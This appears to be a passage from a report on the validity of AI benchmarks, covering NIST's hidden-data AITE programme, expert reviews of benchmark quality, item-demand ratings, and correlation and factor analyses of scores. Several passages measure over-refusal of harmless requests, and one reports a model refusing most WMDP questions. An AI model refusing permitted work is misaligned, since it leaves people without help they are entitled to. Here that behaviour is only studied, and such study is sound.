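Older campaigns could often rely on participants not having seen the test data. That is harder to ensure now that developers train models on vast amounts of text and images from the internet. NIST responded in July 2026 by launching the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which keeps its test data hidden from model developers.

NIST's road map for the programme (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers submit an original dataset that others can't access, together with a meaningful task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data and metrics. NIST acts as a neutral third party and publishes scores on a leaderboard with their margins of uncertainty. Participation is voluntary. The programme began with three tests, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases to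 hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas.

NIST (2019) had already planned a similar evaluation for systems that detect activities in long videos, using sequestered data, its own hardware and a public leaderboard. AITE applies this approach much more broadly. It is also less like a traditional campaign, because the systems don't all compete on a single date. NIST tests models in order of arrival, as capacity allows, so AITE works more like a benchmark to which NIST controls access.

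Sequestering the test data protects the scores from contamination, but it conflicts with Avrin's advice to publish datasets with the results. Once an institute publishes a test set, others can look for wrong answers and gaps in coverage, but developers can also train on it. NIST can reuse its hidden data, but outsiders have to rely on NIST's descriptions of it. If GSM8K had been hidden, readers could not have spotted the error in the answer about Tina's sodas.

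#### The first three tests

All the initial tests give a model images and text and ask for an answer in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the number of trials and the metric for each:

| Test | What the model has to do | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Estimate from an image of electrical measurements whether a device shows two dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error |
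| Human genome variants | Decide whether a list of genetic variants in an image is entirely correct | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety events | Decide whether three video frames show evidence of an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost |

A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that can hold individual electrons, and researchers currently tune such devices largely by trial and error.

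Most of a genome contains no variants, so NIST (2026) selected data from difficult regions for its genome test. This sample is biased for estimating a model's error rate over the whole genome, but it may be representative for finding out whether a model can help experts with the cases that take up their time.

The public safety test shows that hidden data isn't necessarily realistic. NIST (2026) built it from scripted videos, mostly filmed at a distance. When a video shows an event, the three frames come from the event's start, middle and end. Nobody picks out those moments for a dispatcher watching live cameras. The test may fairly measure whether a model can recognise an emergency in well-chosen pictures, but monitoring a city's cameras involves much more.

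Its scoring rule matters even more. NIST gives a false alarm 20 times the cost of a missed event and assumes that events occur in 1% of cases. After scaling, the formula is:

score = miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate

Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers "no" scores 1. With 3,000 trials, a single false alarm adds at least 0.66. A model that detected every event but raised two false alarms would therefore score at least 1.32, worse than the model that always answers "no".

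A dispatcher with thousands of cameras might want a rule like this, because even a low false-alarm rate would produce a constant stream of useless alerts. But the rule seems at odds with NIST's own reason for the test, which is that a slow response to an emergency can lead to deaths. A fire service could reasonably prefer the opposite weighting and might then rank the same models differently. The leaderboard will therefore show which model is best only for users who weigh errors as NIST does.

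#### Early results

The first scores in NIST's *AITE Test Results* are for one unnamed open-source model from autumn 2025. On the public safety test, it scored 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.10). If that figure is on the scale above, the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events.

The model's average error rate on the genome test was 0.56 (interval 0.55 to 0.57). Tossing a coin or always giving the same answer would give 0.50, so the model did worse than chance, and the narrow interval makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. A user can't tell from this result whether the model misread the images or misunderstood the question, and would need to know which before giving up on it. Results from one older model also can't be used to predict how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

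NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, because the programme still has few of either. NIST hopes that some generalisation will become possible as the number grows. More tests would help if they varied the kind of task as well as the subject. A hundred image tests with yes-or-no answers would cover many subjects but leave out conversation, planning and work that takes several days.

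## What larger expert reviews found

The 36 instruments and eight campaigns are small samples. Since 2024, several teams have asked similar questions about larger numbers of benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, the review most directly relevant to validity, Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmarks for language models.

The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then removed papers that weren't mainly about a new benchmark or whose benchmark needed more than text and images, which left 522. Twenty-nine reviewers read the papers in their areas of expertise and kept 445. To check the model's filtering, the researchers sorted 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand. The model had kept eight of the nine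 they judged relevant, so the review probably missed some benchmarks, though nine papers are too few to estimate how many. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

The reviewers used a codebook that covered, in order, the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure, the task, the metric, and the authors' claims. One reviewer coded each paper. A second sorted the answers into fixed options for counting, and the first checked the sorting. Two reviewers independently coded 46 randomly chosen papers to measure agreement.

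The table gives the findings closest to the rubric's facets, with the Brennan–Prediger value for each question.

| Question | Finding | Related facet | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the phenomenon a general capability or a specific application? | 321 general, 118 specific | Capability | 0.22 |
| Does the paper define the phenomenon? | 78.2% do | Capability | 0.07 |
| Do people widely agree on the definition? | 47.8% of definitions are contested | Capability | 0.32 |
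| How did the authors choose the items? | 12.3% used only convenience sampling, another 27.0% used it in part | Coverage | 0.12 |
| Would anyone really use a model this way? | Under 10% use complete real-world tasks | Realism | 0.15 |
| Do the authors offer evidence of validity? | 53.4% do | None | 0.31 |
| Do they use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests? | 16.0% do | Reliability | Not given |

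Convenience sampling means using whatever questions are easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that people can handle on paper. A model's AIME score is poor evidence of how it would do with larger numbers. But a convenience sample isn't always BIASED, since the original exam may have covered its subject well, and a carefully targeted sample can still be skewed. So the 39% of benchmarks that used some convenience sampling can't be compared directly with the 27% of OECD ratings that were BIASED.

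The results on realism differ from the OECD ones, where about 80% of ratings were REALISTIC, probably in large part because the raters had different options. Bean's reviewers had separate options for complete real-world tasks (such as writing a database query that someone has asked for), partly real tasks (such as shopping on a mock website), exam-style questions, and wholly constructed tasks. A rater using the OECD-commissioned rubric could reasonably call several of these REALISTIC.

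The paper's appendix shows that only 23 of the benchmarks, about 5%, included a comparison of their results with a more realistic setting, as someone might compare MedQA scores with how well a model supports doctors in practice. The medical-advice trial showed how important this kind of evidence is. The paper reports the share as 31.2%, but that figure also counts 119 benchmarks for which the reviewers had chosen "the benchmark is itself realistic".

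The clearest finding on specificity is that 21.1% of benchmarks require a structured output format such as JSON. A model that reasons well but makes formatting mistakes will lose marks on these benchmarks.

The reviewers judged the claims consistent with the paper's own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in only 18, so the main weakness of these papers seems to be missing evidence rather than obvious exaggeration. The reviewers assessed only what a benchmark's creators claimed, and a model developer who later quotes the score may claim much more.

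### How firm the percentages are

The Brennan–Prediger value of 0.524 is an average over 30 questions that varied widely in difficulty. Reviewers nearly always agreed on whether a benchmark was publicly available (0.94) and usually agreed on whether the paper compared models with people (0.61). They agreed far less on most of the questions used for the main findings, much as in the four-rater study.

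Agreement was lowest on the question about definitions, where the two reviewers gave the same answer for 22 of 41 papers (53.7%). (The other five of the 46 were apparently papers that at least one reviewer wanted to exclude.) In each of the 19 disagreements, one reviewer answered "no", so at least 23% of all the answers were "no", compared with about 22% in the full review. If the 41 papers were typical, another reviewer would have found a definition in almost every paper recorded as lacking one. The reported total of 78.2% of papers with a definition may still be roughly right, but the dataset is not a reliable way to look up which benchmarks lack one.

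The main text says 47.8% of the phenomena have contested definitions, but the appendix lists 225 as contested and 203 as widely agreed, which would make the contested share 53%. The main text may have swapped the two shares, but about half are contested either way.

The reviewers agreed on realism for 32% of papers. The coefficient implies that they had five options, so random choices would have agreed 20% of the time. The use of statistical methods (the 16.0% figure) should be easier to judge, since a confidence interval is either in the paper or not, but the agreement table has no row for statistical methods.

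Bean and colleagues acknowledge that they had too many papers to assign more than a few reviewers to each, and that the interpretive questions need better definitions. Their percentages are good enough to show that convenience sampling is common and fully realistic tasks are rare, but too uncertain to track small changes from year to year.

### Eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turned the findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist:

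1. Define the phenomenon, including what it leaves out. If it has several parts, measure them separately.
2. Measure only the phenomenon. If answers must be in a strict format, test formatting on its own too.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task, for example by random or stratified sampling. A small, well-designed set can be better than a large one.
4. When reusing a dataset, explain its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
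5. Prepare for data contamination by checking for it and keeping some items private.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Study the errors. If models fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon, the benchmark needs changing.
8. Justify the chain of choices from the definition to the final claim, and discuss the trade-offs.

The second and third correspond closely to specificity and coverage. The seventh matches none of the facets, and it may be the most useful for validity because it requires someone to look at what models do. If most errors on a legal reasoning benchmark come from misread dates, the benchmark is partly a test of reading dates, regardless of its documentation.

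Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every item on their checklist. They suggest that authors publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain each item they skipped. Later reviewers would then at least know what was skipped and why.

### BetterBench

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier checklist, covers much more than validity. Its 46 criteria draw on the research literature and on interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users of models. They apply to a benchmark's design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. They include whether its creators define the tested ability, provide a script that reproduces their results, name a licence and give users a contact for reporting problems.

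A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it and 0 otherwise. At least two authors scored each benchmark separately, then agreed on a final score. The authors consider an average of 10 reasonably good.

Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots). The average scores were 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and 6.2 for implementation. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results. Fourteen (58%) reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty. That share is high, but lower than the 84% of Bean's sample that had neither uncertainty estimates nor statistical tests. The samples differ because Reuel and colleagues favoured benchmarks that developers commonly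 use.

MMLU, a widely quoted set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, scored lowest, with a weighted average of 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. Reuel and colleagues criticise developers for reporting results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. But this average is probably the paper's "usability" score, which combines implementation, documentation and maintenance and leaves out design. If so, MMLU's lower score is a reason to expect trouble running or reproducing it, but is little evidence of which benchmark better measures knowledge or reasoning.

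BetterBench weights all criteria equally, so comments in the code count as much as a definition of the tested ability. It also leaves out criteria that depend on context or that outsiders can't easily check. It states that judging construct validity would take in-depth analysis by experts in each subject and was beyond its scope. BetterBench is therefore best used to check whether a benchmark's makers did the basic work, which is also how the paper describes it.

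#### What came after

The same team summarised the results for policymakers in Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024). The BetterBench website lets developers submit benchmarks and request re-assessments, though its front page still describes the original 24.

Other researchers have adapted BetterBench's criteria. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) adopted 19 of the practices as ways to reduce specific risks. This is a sensible change because it links each practice to something that can go wrong. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) drew partly on BetterBench for a medical checklist, which also has 46 criteria, and applied it to 56 medical benchmarks. A language model gave the first scores, which three researchers then reviewed and adjusted. The study found that 88% of the benchmarks did nothing about data contamination,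 66% were not diverse or representative enough, and half followed no formal medical standard, such as the International Classification of Diseases.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks and recommends borrowing from risk management, including mapping what can and can't be measured.

### Two reviews with higher agreement

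In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examined whether 16 benchmarks measure what matters when a person works with a system. Many of these benchmarks test how truthful, helpful or obedient a model's answers are. The rubric has eight dimensions, including whether the system clarifies vague requests, remembers earlier parts of a conversation and helps users check its answers. A benchmark gets 0 if it ignores a dimension, 1 if it touches on it and 2 if it explicitly measures it.

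Two trained coders from outside the author team worked separately. They had written definitions for every score, which the team fixed in advance and tightened in two places after a pilot on two benchmarks. For every score above zero, the coders had to record supporting evidence from the benchmark's paper. Cohen's kappa was 0.85 for the first 11 benchmarks, 0.93 for five added later and 0.87 overall. (Recomputing from the published scores gives 0.89 for the later five and 0.86 overall, which changes nothing important.)

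All 16 benchmarks scored 0 on helping users check answers. All but one also scored 0 on letting users steer how the model works, and the exception, the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, scored 1. These zeros show a gap in the range of available tests, not necessarily a fault in any one of them. IFEval, for example, can be a good test of whether models follow instructions without testing anything else.

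WildBench takes its 1,024 tasks from more than a million real conversations with chatbots, but it doesn't test real conversation because it scores only a single response to each task. As a result, it got only two scores above zero in the study.

The other review, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), concerns what developers and outsiders publish about AI's effects on society. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues rated 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. They scored the reporting on seven subjects, such as bias, privacy and carbon emissions, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly). Each of 390 items was rated independently by two of the 16 annotators. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75 for the developers' reports and 0.83 for the later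 sources.

Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the search method. The researchers looked for third-party papers about these subjects, while a developer's report got a 0 for every subject it left out. The decline in developers' reporting over time is harder to explain this way. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

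### Better rubrics or easier questions?

The three reviews report different coefficients, so the table also gives the agreement before any correction for chance.

| Review | Ratings compared | Uncorrected agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | 30 questions on up to 46 papers | 68% | 0.52 (Brennan–Prediger) |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | 8 dimensions of 16 benchmarks | 94% | 0.87 (Cohen's kappa) |
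| Reuel and colleagues, social impacts | 390 items | 85% | 0.75 and 0.83 (Krippendorff's alpha) |

The agreement coefficients aren't interchangeable. By Caban's coding rules, Cohen's kappa suits the one fixed pair of coders in the deployment study but not annotators who work in changing pairs. The alpha in the social-impact study also counts near misses, such as a 2 against a 3, as partial agreement. This raises its values, though 85% of the study's paired ratings were identical.

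Some of the high agreement comes from obvious zeros. In the deployment study, 93 of the 128 final scores were 0, and kappa was undefined for the dimension about checking answers because both coders gave 0 to all of the first 11 benchmarks. Counting only the 39 scores where at least one coder gave more than 0 is a fairer test. The coders agreed on 31 of these (79%), which is still much higher than the agreement among Bean's reviewers on sampling or realism.

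The deployment study's questions were also easier. A coder can usually tell from a benchmark's scoring rules whether it gives points for asking a clarifying question, but judging whether a definition of "reasoning" is contested takes knowledge of a whole field. In Bean's review, agreement among the same reviewers using the same codebook ranged from 0.07 to 0.95 depending on the question, which is strong evidence that the kind of question matters. Even in the deployment study, kappa fell to 0.58 on clarifying vague requests, where coders had to decide whether a benchmark measured this deliberately or only incidentally.

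But easy questions can't be the whole explanation, because "Does the paper explicitly define what it measures?" sounds like a simple yes-or-no question and had the lowest agreement of all. Reviewers may have disagreed about what counts as a definition, such as whether a list of example tasks or a sentence in the introduction is enough. A rubric with written thresholds and a required quotation would probably have settled many of these cases. The number of raters is a less likely cause, because the social-impact study used 16 annotators and still had good agreement.

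Neither careful procedures nor expertise guarantees agreement. In *Frontier Lag* (2026), two coders independently recorded which model each paper mainly evaluated. Their kappa was 0.68, although the protocol required at least 0.80. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) asked specialists in fields such as psychology to judge chatbot conversations. On the four measures where several experts rated the same items, alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.54.

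Easier questions probably explain more of the difference than better rubrics do. Better rubrics probably help most when a question is factual but loosely worded. To test this, two groups could answer Bean's hardest questions, one using the original codebook and the other using fixed thresholds and required quotations. If agreement on sampling and realism stayed low in both groups, the remaining disagreement would be about validity itself.

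Making questions easier to answer can make them less useful for judging validity. Reviewers would agree more often on "Does the paper report how it chose its items?" than on "Are the items representative?", but a paper can clearly report a bad method.

### What documents can't show

All these reviews judge benchmarks, or reports about models, mainly from published material. By its own account, the social-impact study rated whether reporting was present, not whether the evaluations were sound.

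A benchmark can do well on most checklists and still be a poor test. Suppose a developer defines legal reasoning carefully, hires lawyers to write the questions, and publishes the code and confidence intervals. If the correct option is usually the longest one, a model could score well without knowing any law. Another team might draw a random sample of real customer emails, have experienced staff write the answers, and release it all with a two-page description. That benchmark would do badly on most checklists, but it might predict very well which model gives customers the right answers.

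Developers may also have done work that they don't report. One developer whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies "just don't report anything". A company that reports no emissions may still know them exactly. Similarly, the 88% of medical benchmarks that don't address contamination aren't necessarily contaminated.

How much this matters depends partly on what validity means. For Messick and the *Standards*, users have little reason to trust an undocumented test, even if it happens to work. For Borsboom, the test with the two-page description may be valid, but the reviewer can't tell. On either view, a buyer needs to see more before relying on the score.

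Reviewers can interview benchmark developers to learn about some of the problems that papers introducing a benchmark have little reason to dwell on. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, who described a tension between how useful they meant their benchmarks to be and how useful they thought the benchmarks were in practice. They found it hard to get raters to agree while building the tests, and were unsure how to deal with doubts about whether results hold outside the tests.

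Authors may also assume quality without checking it. *BenchMarker* (2026) surveyed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control. Several of those papers took questions from human exams and assumed the questions were good, but *BenchMarker* found flaws in exam questions too.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the design of 60 benchmarks with their leaderboard scores. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are near the highest any model has reached and too close together to tell the models apart. Nearly half were saturated. Keeping the test set private, a recommended safeguard, made little difference, but benchmarks put together by experts were less likely to be saturated. Only four of the 60 were private, so the finding about private test sets is weak, and the finding about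 experts may partly reflect differences in the benchmarks' ages. Saturation also doesn't prove that a test is invalid, since models may have mastered what it measures.

Akhtar and colleagues at least checked design features against results. A more direct test of the checklists would compare how well benchmarks with high and low checklist scores predict performance outside the benchmark. If both groups predicted it equally well, the checklists would be measuring little more than good documentation.

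## What test items and model scores show about coverage and specificity

Researchers can also check what a benchmark measures without relying on its documentation. They can rate what each question demands and look for patterns in which models get which questions right. Language models now do much of the rating, because large benchmarks have too many questions for a few experts to read.

### Rating what each item demands

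*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (preprint 2025, *Nature* 2026), presents 18 rubrics for rating individual test items. Each rubric rates one demand of an item from 0 (none) to 5 or more, with three example items for every level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences.

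The last two rubrics rate how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need to complete it. Both can make an item harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. A model is less likely to have memorised an unusual puzzle than a common one, and ten easy sums are harder than one only because there are ten chances to make a mistake. A separate score records the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

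The Sally-Anne test, a famous psychology puzzle, shows how the ratings work. Sally leaves her marble in a basket, and while she is away Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it, and the answer is the basket, because she doesn't know it was moved. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this could be level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The other ratings help explain why a correct answer might not mean much. The puzzle appears in many textbooks, so it would presumably get a very low rating for unusualness. If the only options are the basket and the box, a model that guesses will be right half the time.

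Suppose a benchmark of social understanding consisted entirely of such puzzles. Its demand profile, which counts the items at each level of each demand, would have a single spike at level 4 for modelling minds. A model that could handle only level 1 and one that could handle level 3 would both do badly, so the benchmark would hardly distinguish them. Zhou and colleagues call this a lack of sensitivity. If the puzzles were hidden in long legal contracts, the profile would also show high demands for reading and legal knowledge, and the benchmark would lack specificity.

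A profile also shows how much of an ability each item needs, which the OECD-commissioned rubric leaves out because it has only two values. For PIQA, the physical common-sense benchmark that raters often called CONTAMINATED, a profile would show how many questions need verbal comprehension and how much they need. But it wouldn't show whether a benchmark covers its subject well. A medical benchmark could have items at every level and no questions about children, and its profile wouldn't reveal the gap, because the rubrics record how much applied science an item needs but not which part of it.

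Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. Many of the benchmarks lacked sensitivity, specificity or both. TimeQA, TimeDial and a set of GRE and GMAT questions made low demands throughout, so they may be too easy. TempReason and TruthQuest each target a single domain but often made high demands in other domains. Most benchmarks hardly tested spatial reasoning or modelling minds.

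#### Checking GPT-4o's ratings

To check the ratings, Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample of the items. They used the r_WG index to measure how closely the five agreed, based on the spread of their ratings relative to the spread that random ratings would have. The index ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the 18 demands and averaged 0.83, and researchers usually consider 0.7 good. The five people then agreed on one rating for each item.

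GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, with a minimum of about 0.75. The preprint gives this average as r_WG in one place and as a Spearman correlation in another. A Spearman correlation compares only rank order, so it would be perfect even if GPT-4o had rated every item exactly one level too high.

Agreement doesn't prove that ratings are correct, so Zhou and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o's ratings could predict which items a model would get right.

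#### Predicting success on new items

They first estimated each model's ability on each of the 18 scales as the level at which it succeeded half the time, using only items where no other demand was higher than the demand on that scale. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant items correctly. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest items would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its estimated ability at 4.3. The estimate therefore depends much less than an average score does on how many hard questions the test contains.

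Comparing a model's abilities with an item's demands gives a prediction of whether the model will succeed and a reason for it. In an example from the preprint, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

For the main test, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, using only an item's 18 demand levels and its guessing score as inputs. On familiar kinds of task, the predictors separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, which included fine-tuned language models, and their probabilities were considerably more accurate. On new tasks and benchmarks, they did substantially better than the best alternative.

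Random ratings couldn't have produced these results, so GPT-4o's ratings evidently contain information about what makes items hard. The results are weaker evidence that each scale measures the ability in its name. The abstraction scale correlated above 0.8 with other scales, and it could help predict success just because it tracks general difficulty. The 15 models, which include OpenAI's o1, are also old by late 2026. Current models would probably answer most of these items correctly, though the scales have no upper limit and researchers can add harder items.

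### Searching for the items a user needs

A benchmark labelled "poetry" may contain no haiku. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for finding such gaps. A user describes a purpose in ordinary language and sees relevant items from more than 20 benchmark suites. GPT-5 mini, a small language model, first writes three example questions that suit the purpose. The tool then finds the stored items closest in meaning to these, and GPT-5 mini removes any that are obviously irrelevant. A search takes about five seconds, so the user can try many versions of a request.

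Diddee and colleagues used the tool to compare closely related purposes in a collection of 70,000 items. When they searched for tasks that involve writing a function in a particular language, 87% of the results were relevant for Python, 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A company that programs in Go would therefore learn little from a high "coding" score about whether a model meets its needs. Relevance varied less between kinds of story, from 76% for fantasy to 52% for historical fiction.

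These percentages describe only the search results, so a low figure could also mean that the search missed suitable items elsewhere in the collection. An ordinary keyword search found similar gaps, which makes missed items a less likely explanation. But only GPT-5 mini judged relevance in this comparison, and its judgements didn't always match people's.

To check it, Diddee and colleagues asked ten practitioners in language technology to judge the top 20 results for each of 71 purposes. Three people judged each result, for a total of 4,260 judgements. Relevant results scored 1, partly relevant results 0.5 and irrelevant results 0.

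| Kind of purpose | Example | Average relevance, people | Average relevance, GPT-5 mini | Agreement between people (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Law | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Skills | Creative writing | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Applications | Winter gardening tips | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Purposes with an established benchmark | Counting calories | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| New purposes from practitioners | Making charts for research | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

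The kappa values are low. For topics, this is probably in part because nearly every answer was the same, but that can't explain the low values further down the table, where answers varied more. Diddee and colleagues report that people mostly disagreed about whether an item was relevant or only partly relevant. If so, the tool is good enough for finding items to read, but small differences between its percentages mean little.

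The first three rows also make the search look better than it is, because people checked only the ten purposes of each kind on which GPT-5 mini had rated the search most highly. In the fourth row, GPT-5 mini rated the search far higher than people did. Diddee and colleagues attribute that gap to a few search requests that were too broad for the specialised benchmarks they were meant to match. A second language model they tried as a judge ranked the results similarly, but two models can easily overrate results in the same way.

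Items on the right topic can still measure the wrong ability. Diddee and colleagues compared how eight models ranked on established benchmarks and on the items their tool retrieved. In one case, the models that did best on a multiple-choice quiz about Hinduism ranked near the bottom on items from HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the likely continuation of a passage. One of those passages is from a guide to learning about ancient Hinduism. Choosing a sensible next sentence for it takes little of the knowledge about gods that the quiz tests.

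### Do tests of the same ability agree?

Model scores can help check for this problem across many benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, their rankings of models should be similar, and closer to each other than to the rankings from a benchmark of something else. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Seventeen benchmarks cover four capabilities: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 cover seven safety concepts, such as bias, privacy and refusing harmful requests.

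Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, or by the categories of an earlier collection called HELM. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model scored little better than the median one, and another four because scores seemed to depend on answer format. On bAbI, for example, models were told to answer in a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a route such as "west north", so 47 of the models got all 52 wrong. Desai and colleagues found these format problems by comparing their rankings with HELM's, but the two studies shared only three models, so they may have missed other such problems.

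They then compared the remaining 48 benchmarks in two ways. The first was the correlation between the model rankings. The second used the individual answers on the 37 benchmarks with items that a model gets either right or wrong, and it assumes that

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted this formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They tested both versions on the 20% of answers they had held back. If separate abilities don't improve the predictions, the answers provide no evidence that the two benchmarks measure different things.

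| Benchmarks | Do they agree with each other? | Are they distinct from other groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, knowledge, comprehension | Mostly | Not from each other |
| Summarisation | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Often weakly | Yes, from over-refusal |
| Over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) | Yes | Yes, from refusal |
| Bias, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour | Often weakly | More closely related to capability tests than to each other |

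The average correlation between tests in the same group was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety concepts. But except for summarisation, tests of one capability correlated as closely with tests of other capabilities as with each other. In predictions of individual answers, assuming a separate ability for each benchmark helped less when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge (a gain of 0.011 in a measure of accuracy) than when both tested reasoning (0.016). A developer who reports progress in both reasoning and knowledge may therefore be reporting largely the same improvement twice.

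The safety tests could be good even though they correlate weakly with one another. Desai and colleagues compare them to the Apgar score, which doctors give newborns by adding up ratings of five signs, such as pulse and breathing. Each sign is useful even if the five don't rise and fall together. Bias may similarly consist of several separate problems. In that case, each test could be sound, but no single test would support the claim that a model is unbiased.

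Refusal and over-refusal scores had a correlation of −0.42, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Using separate abilities instead of one shared ability gave an improvement of 0.062, the largest for any combination. But a single tendency to refuse could produce this pattern, because it would raise one score and lower the other. The version with one shared ability can't represent opposite effects unless one set of scores is reversed, and Desai and colleagues mention doing that only for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Developers should report both scores, but the result doesn't show that two independent traits produce them.

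#### A bias test that may measure reasoning

The benchmark BBQ is meant to measure social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that the correlation between BBQ accuracy and reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than the correlation between BBQ accuracy and other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias result that developers reported when they released GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

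The comparison is weaker evidence of a flaw than it may seem, because bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with each other that even a modest correlation with reasoning would be stronger. Better reasoning could also make a model less biased in practice. Wrong answers could help distinguish bias from carelessness, since a biased model should choose the stereotyped person more often than the other person, while a careless model might choose either. BBQ has a separate bias score for this purpose, but developers report it less often than accuracy.

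WMDP is a clearer case of poor specificity. It tests hazardous knowledge, for example about biological and chemical weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of 1,000 questions, and Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. The model's score therefore depends on both its knowledge and its tendency to refuse, which a regulator would want to measure separately.

#### Does the format matter more than the subject?

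Desai and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks agree because they share a scoring method. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared method predicted similar rankings better (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). When they distinguished only between scoring by a language model and all other scoring, the coefficients were 0.526 for a shared method and −0.058 for a shared concept.

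These figures are hard to interpret because scoring method and subject overlap almost completely in this sample. Language models scored every refusal benchmark except one, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The exception, a multiple-choice test of refusal, resembled other multiple-choice tests more than other refusal tests. That supports the format explanation, but it is only one benchmark.

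Gender and race scores from the same bias benchmark agreed far more closely than gender scores from different benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.72 higher. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as such, gender scores should agree from one benchmark to another. How a bias test is built seems to matter more than which group it concerns.

### Looking for hidden abilities behind the scores

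Comparing two benchmarks at a time can miss patterns that involve many of them. A latent-factor model instead looks for a few hidden abilities, called factors, that could explain all the scores together. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the basic version as

B = LF + E

Here B contains every model's score on every test, and F contains every model's level on each factor. L contains the loadings, which show how strongly each test depends on each factor. E contains errors specific to individual tests, such as those caused by confusing instructions. A factor that loads on all the mathematics tests and little else would be evidence of a distinct mathematical ability, while a factor that loads on every test would suggest that the tests mostly measure one general thing.

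Kearns suspected that this general thing was often just the size of the model. His "structured capabilities" model therefore makes the factors depend on size:

B = L(w log n) + E

In this equation, n is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a language model, and w is how strongly size affects each factor. Each factor also has an error term, so two models of the same size can differ in ability.

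Kearns made a second change because percentages have a ceiling, and on multiple-choice tests guessing also creates a floor. He converted each score B to

B′ = β + (1/α) log[(B − c) / (1 − B)]

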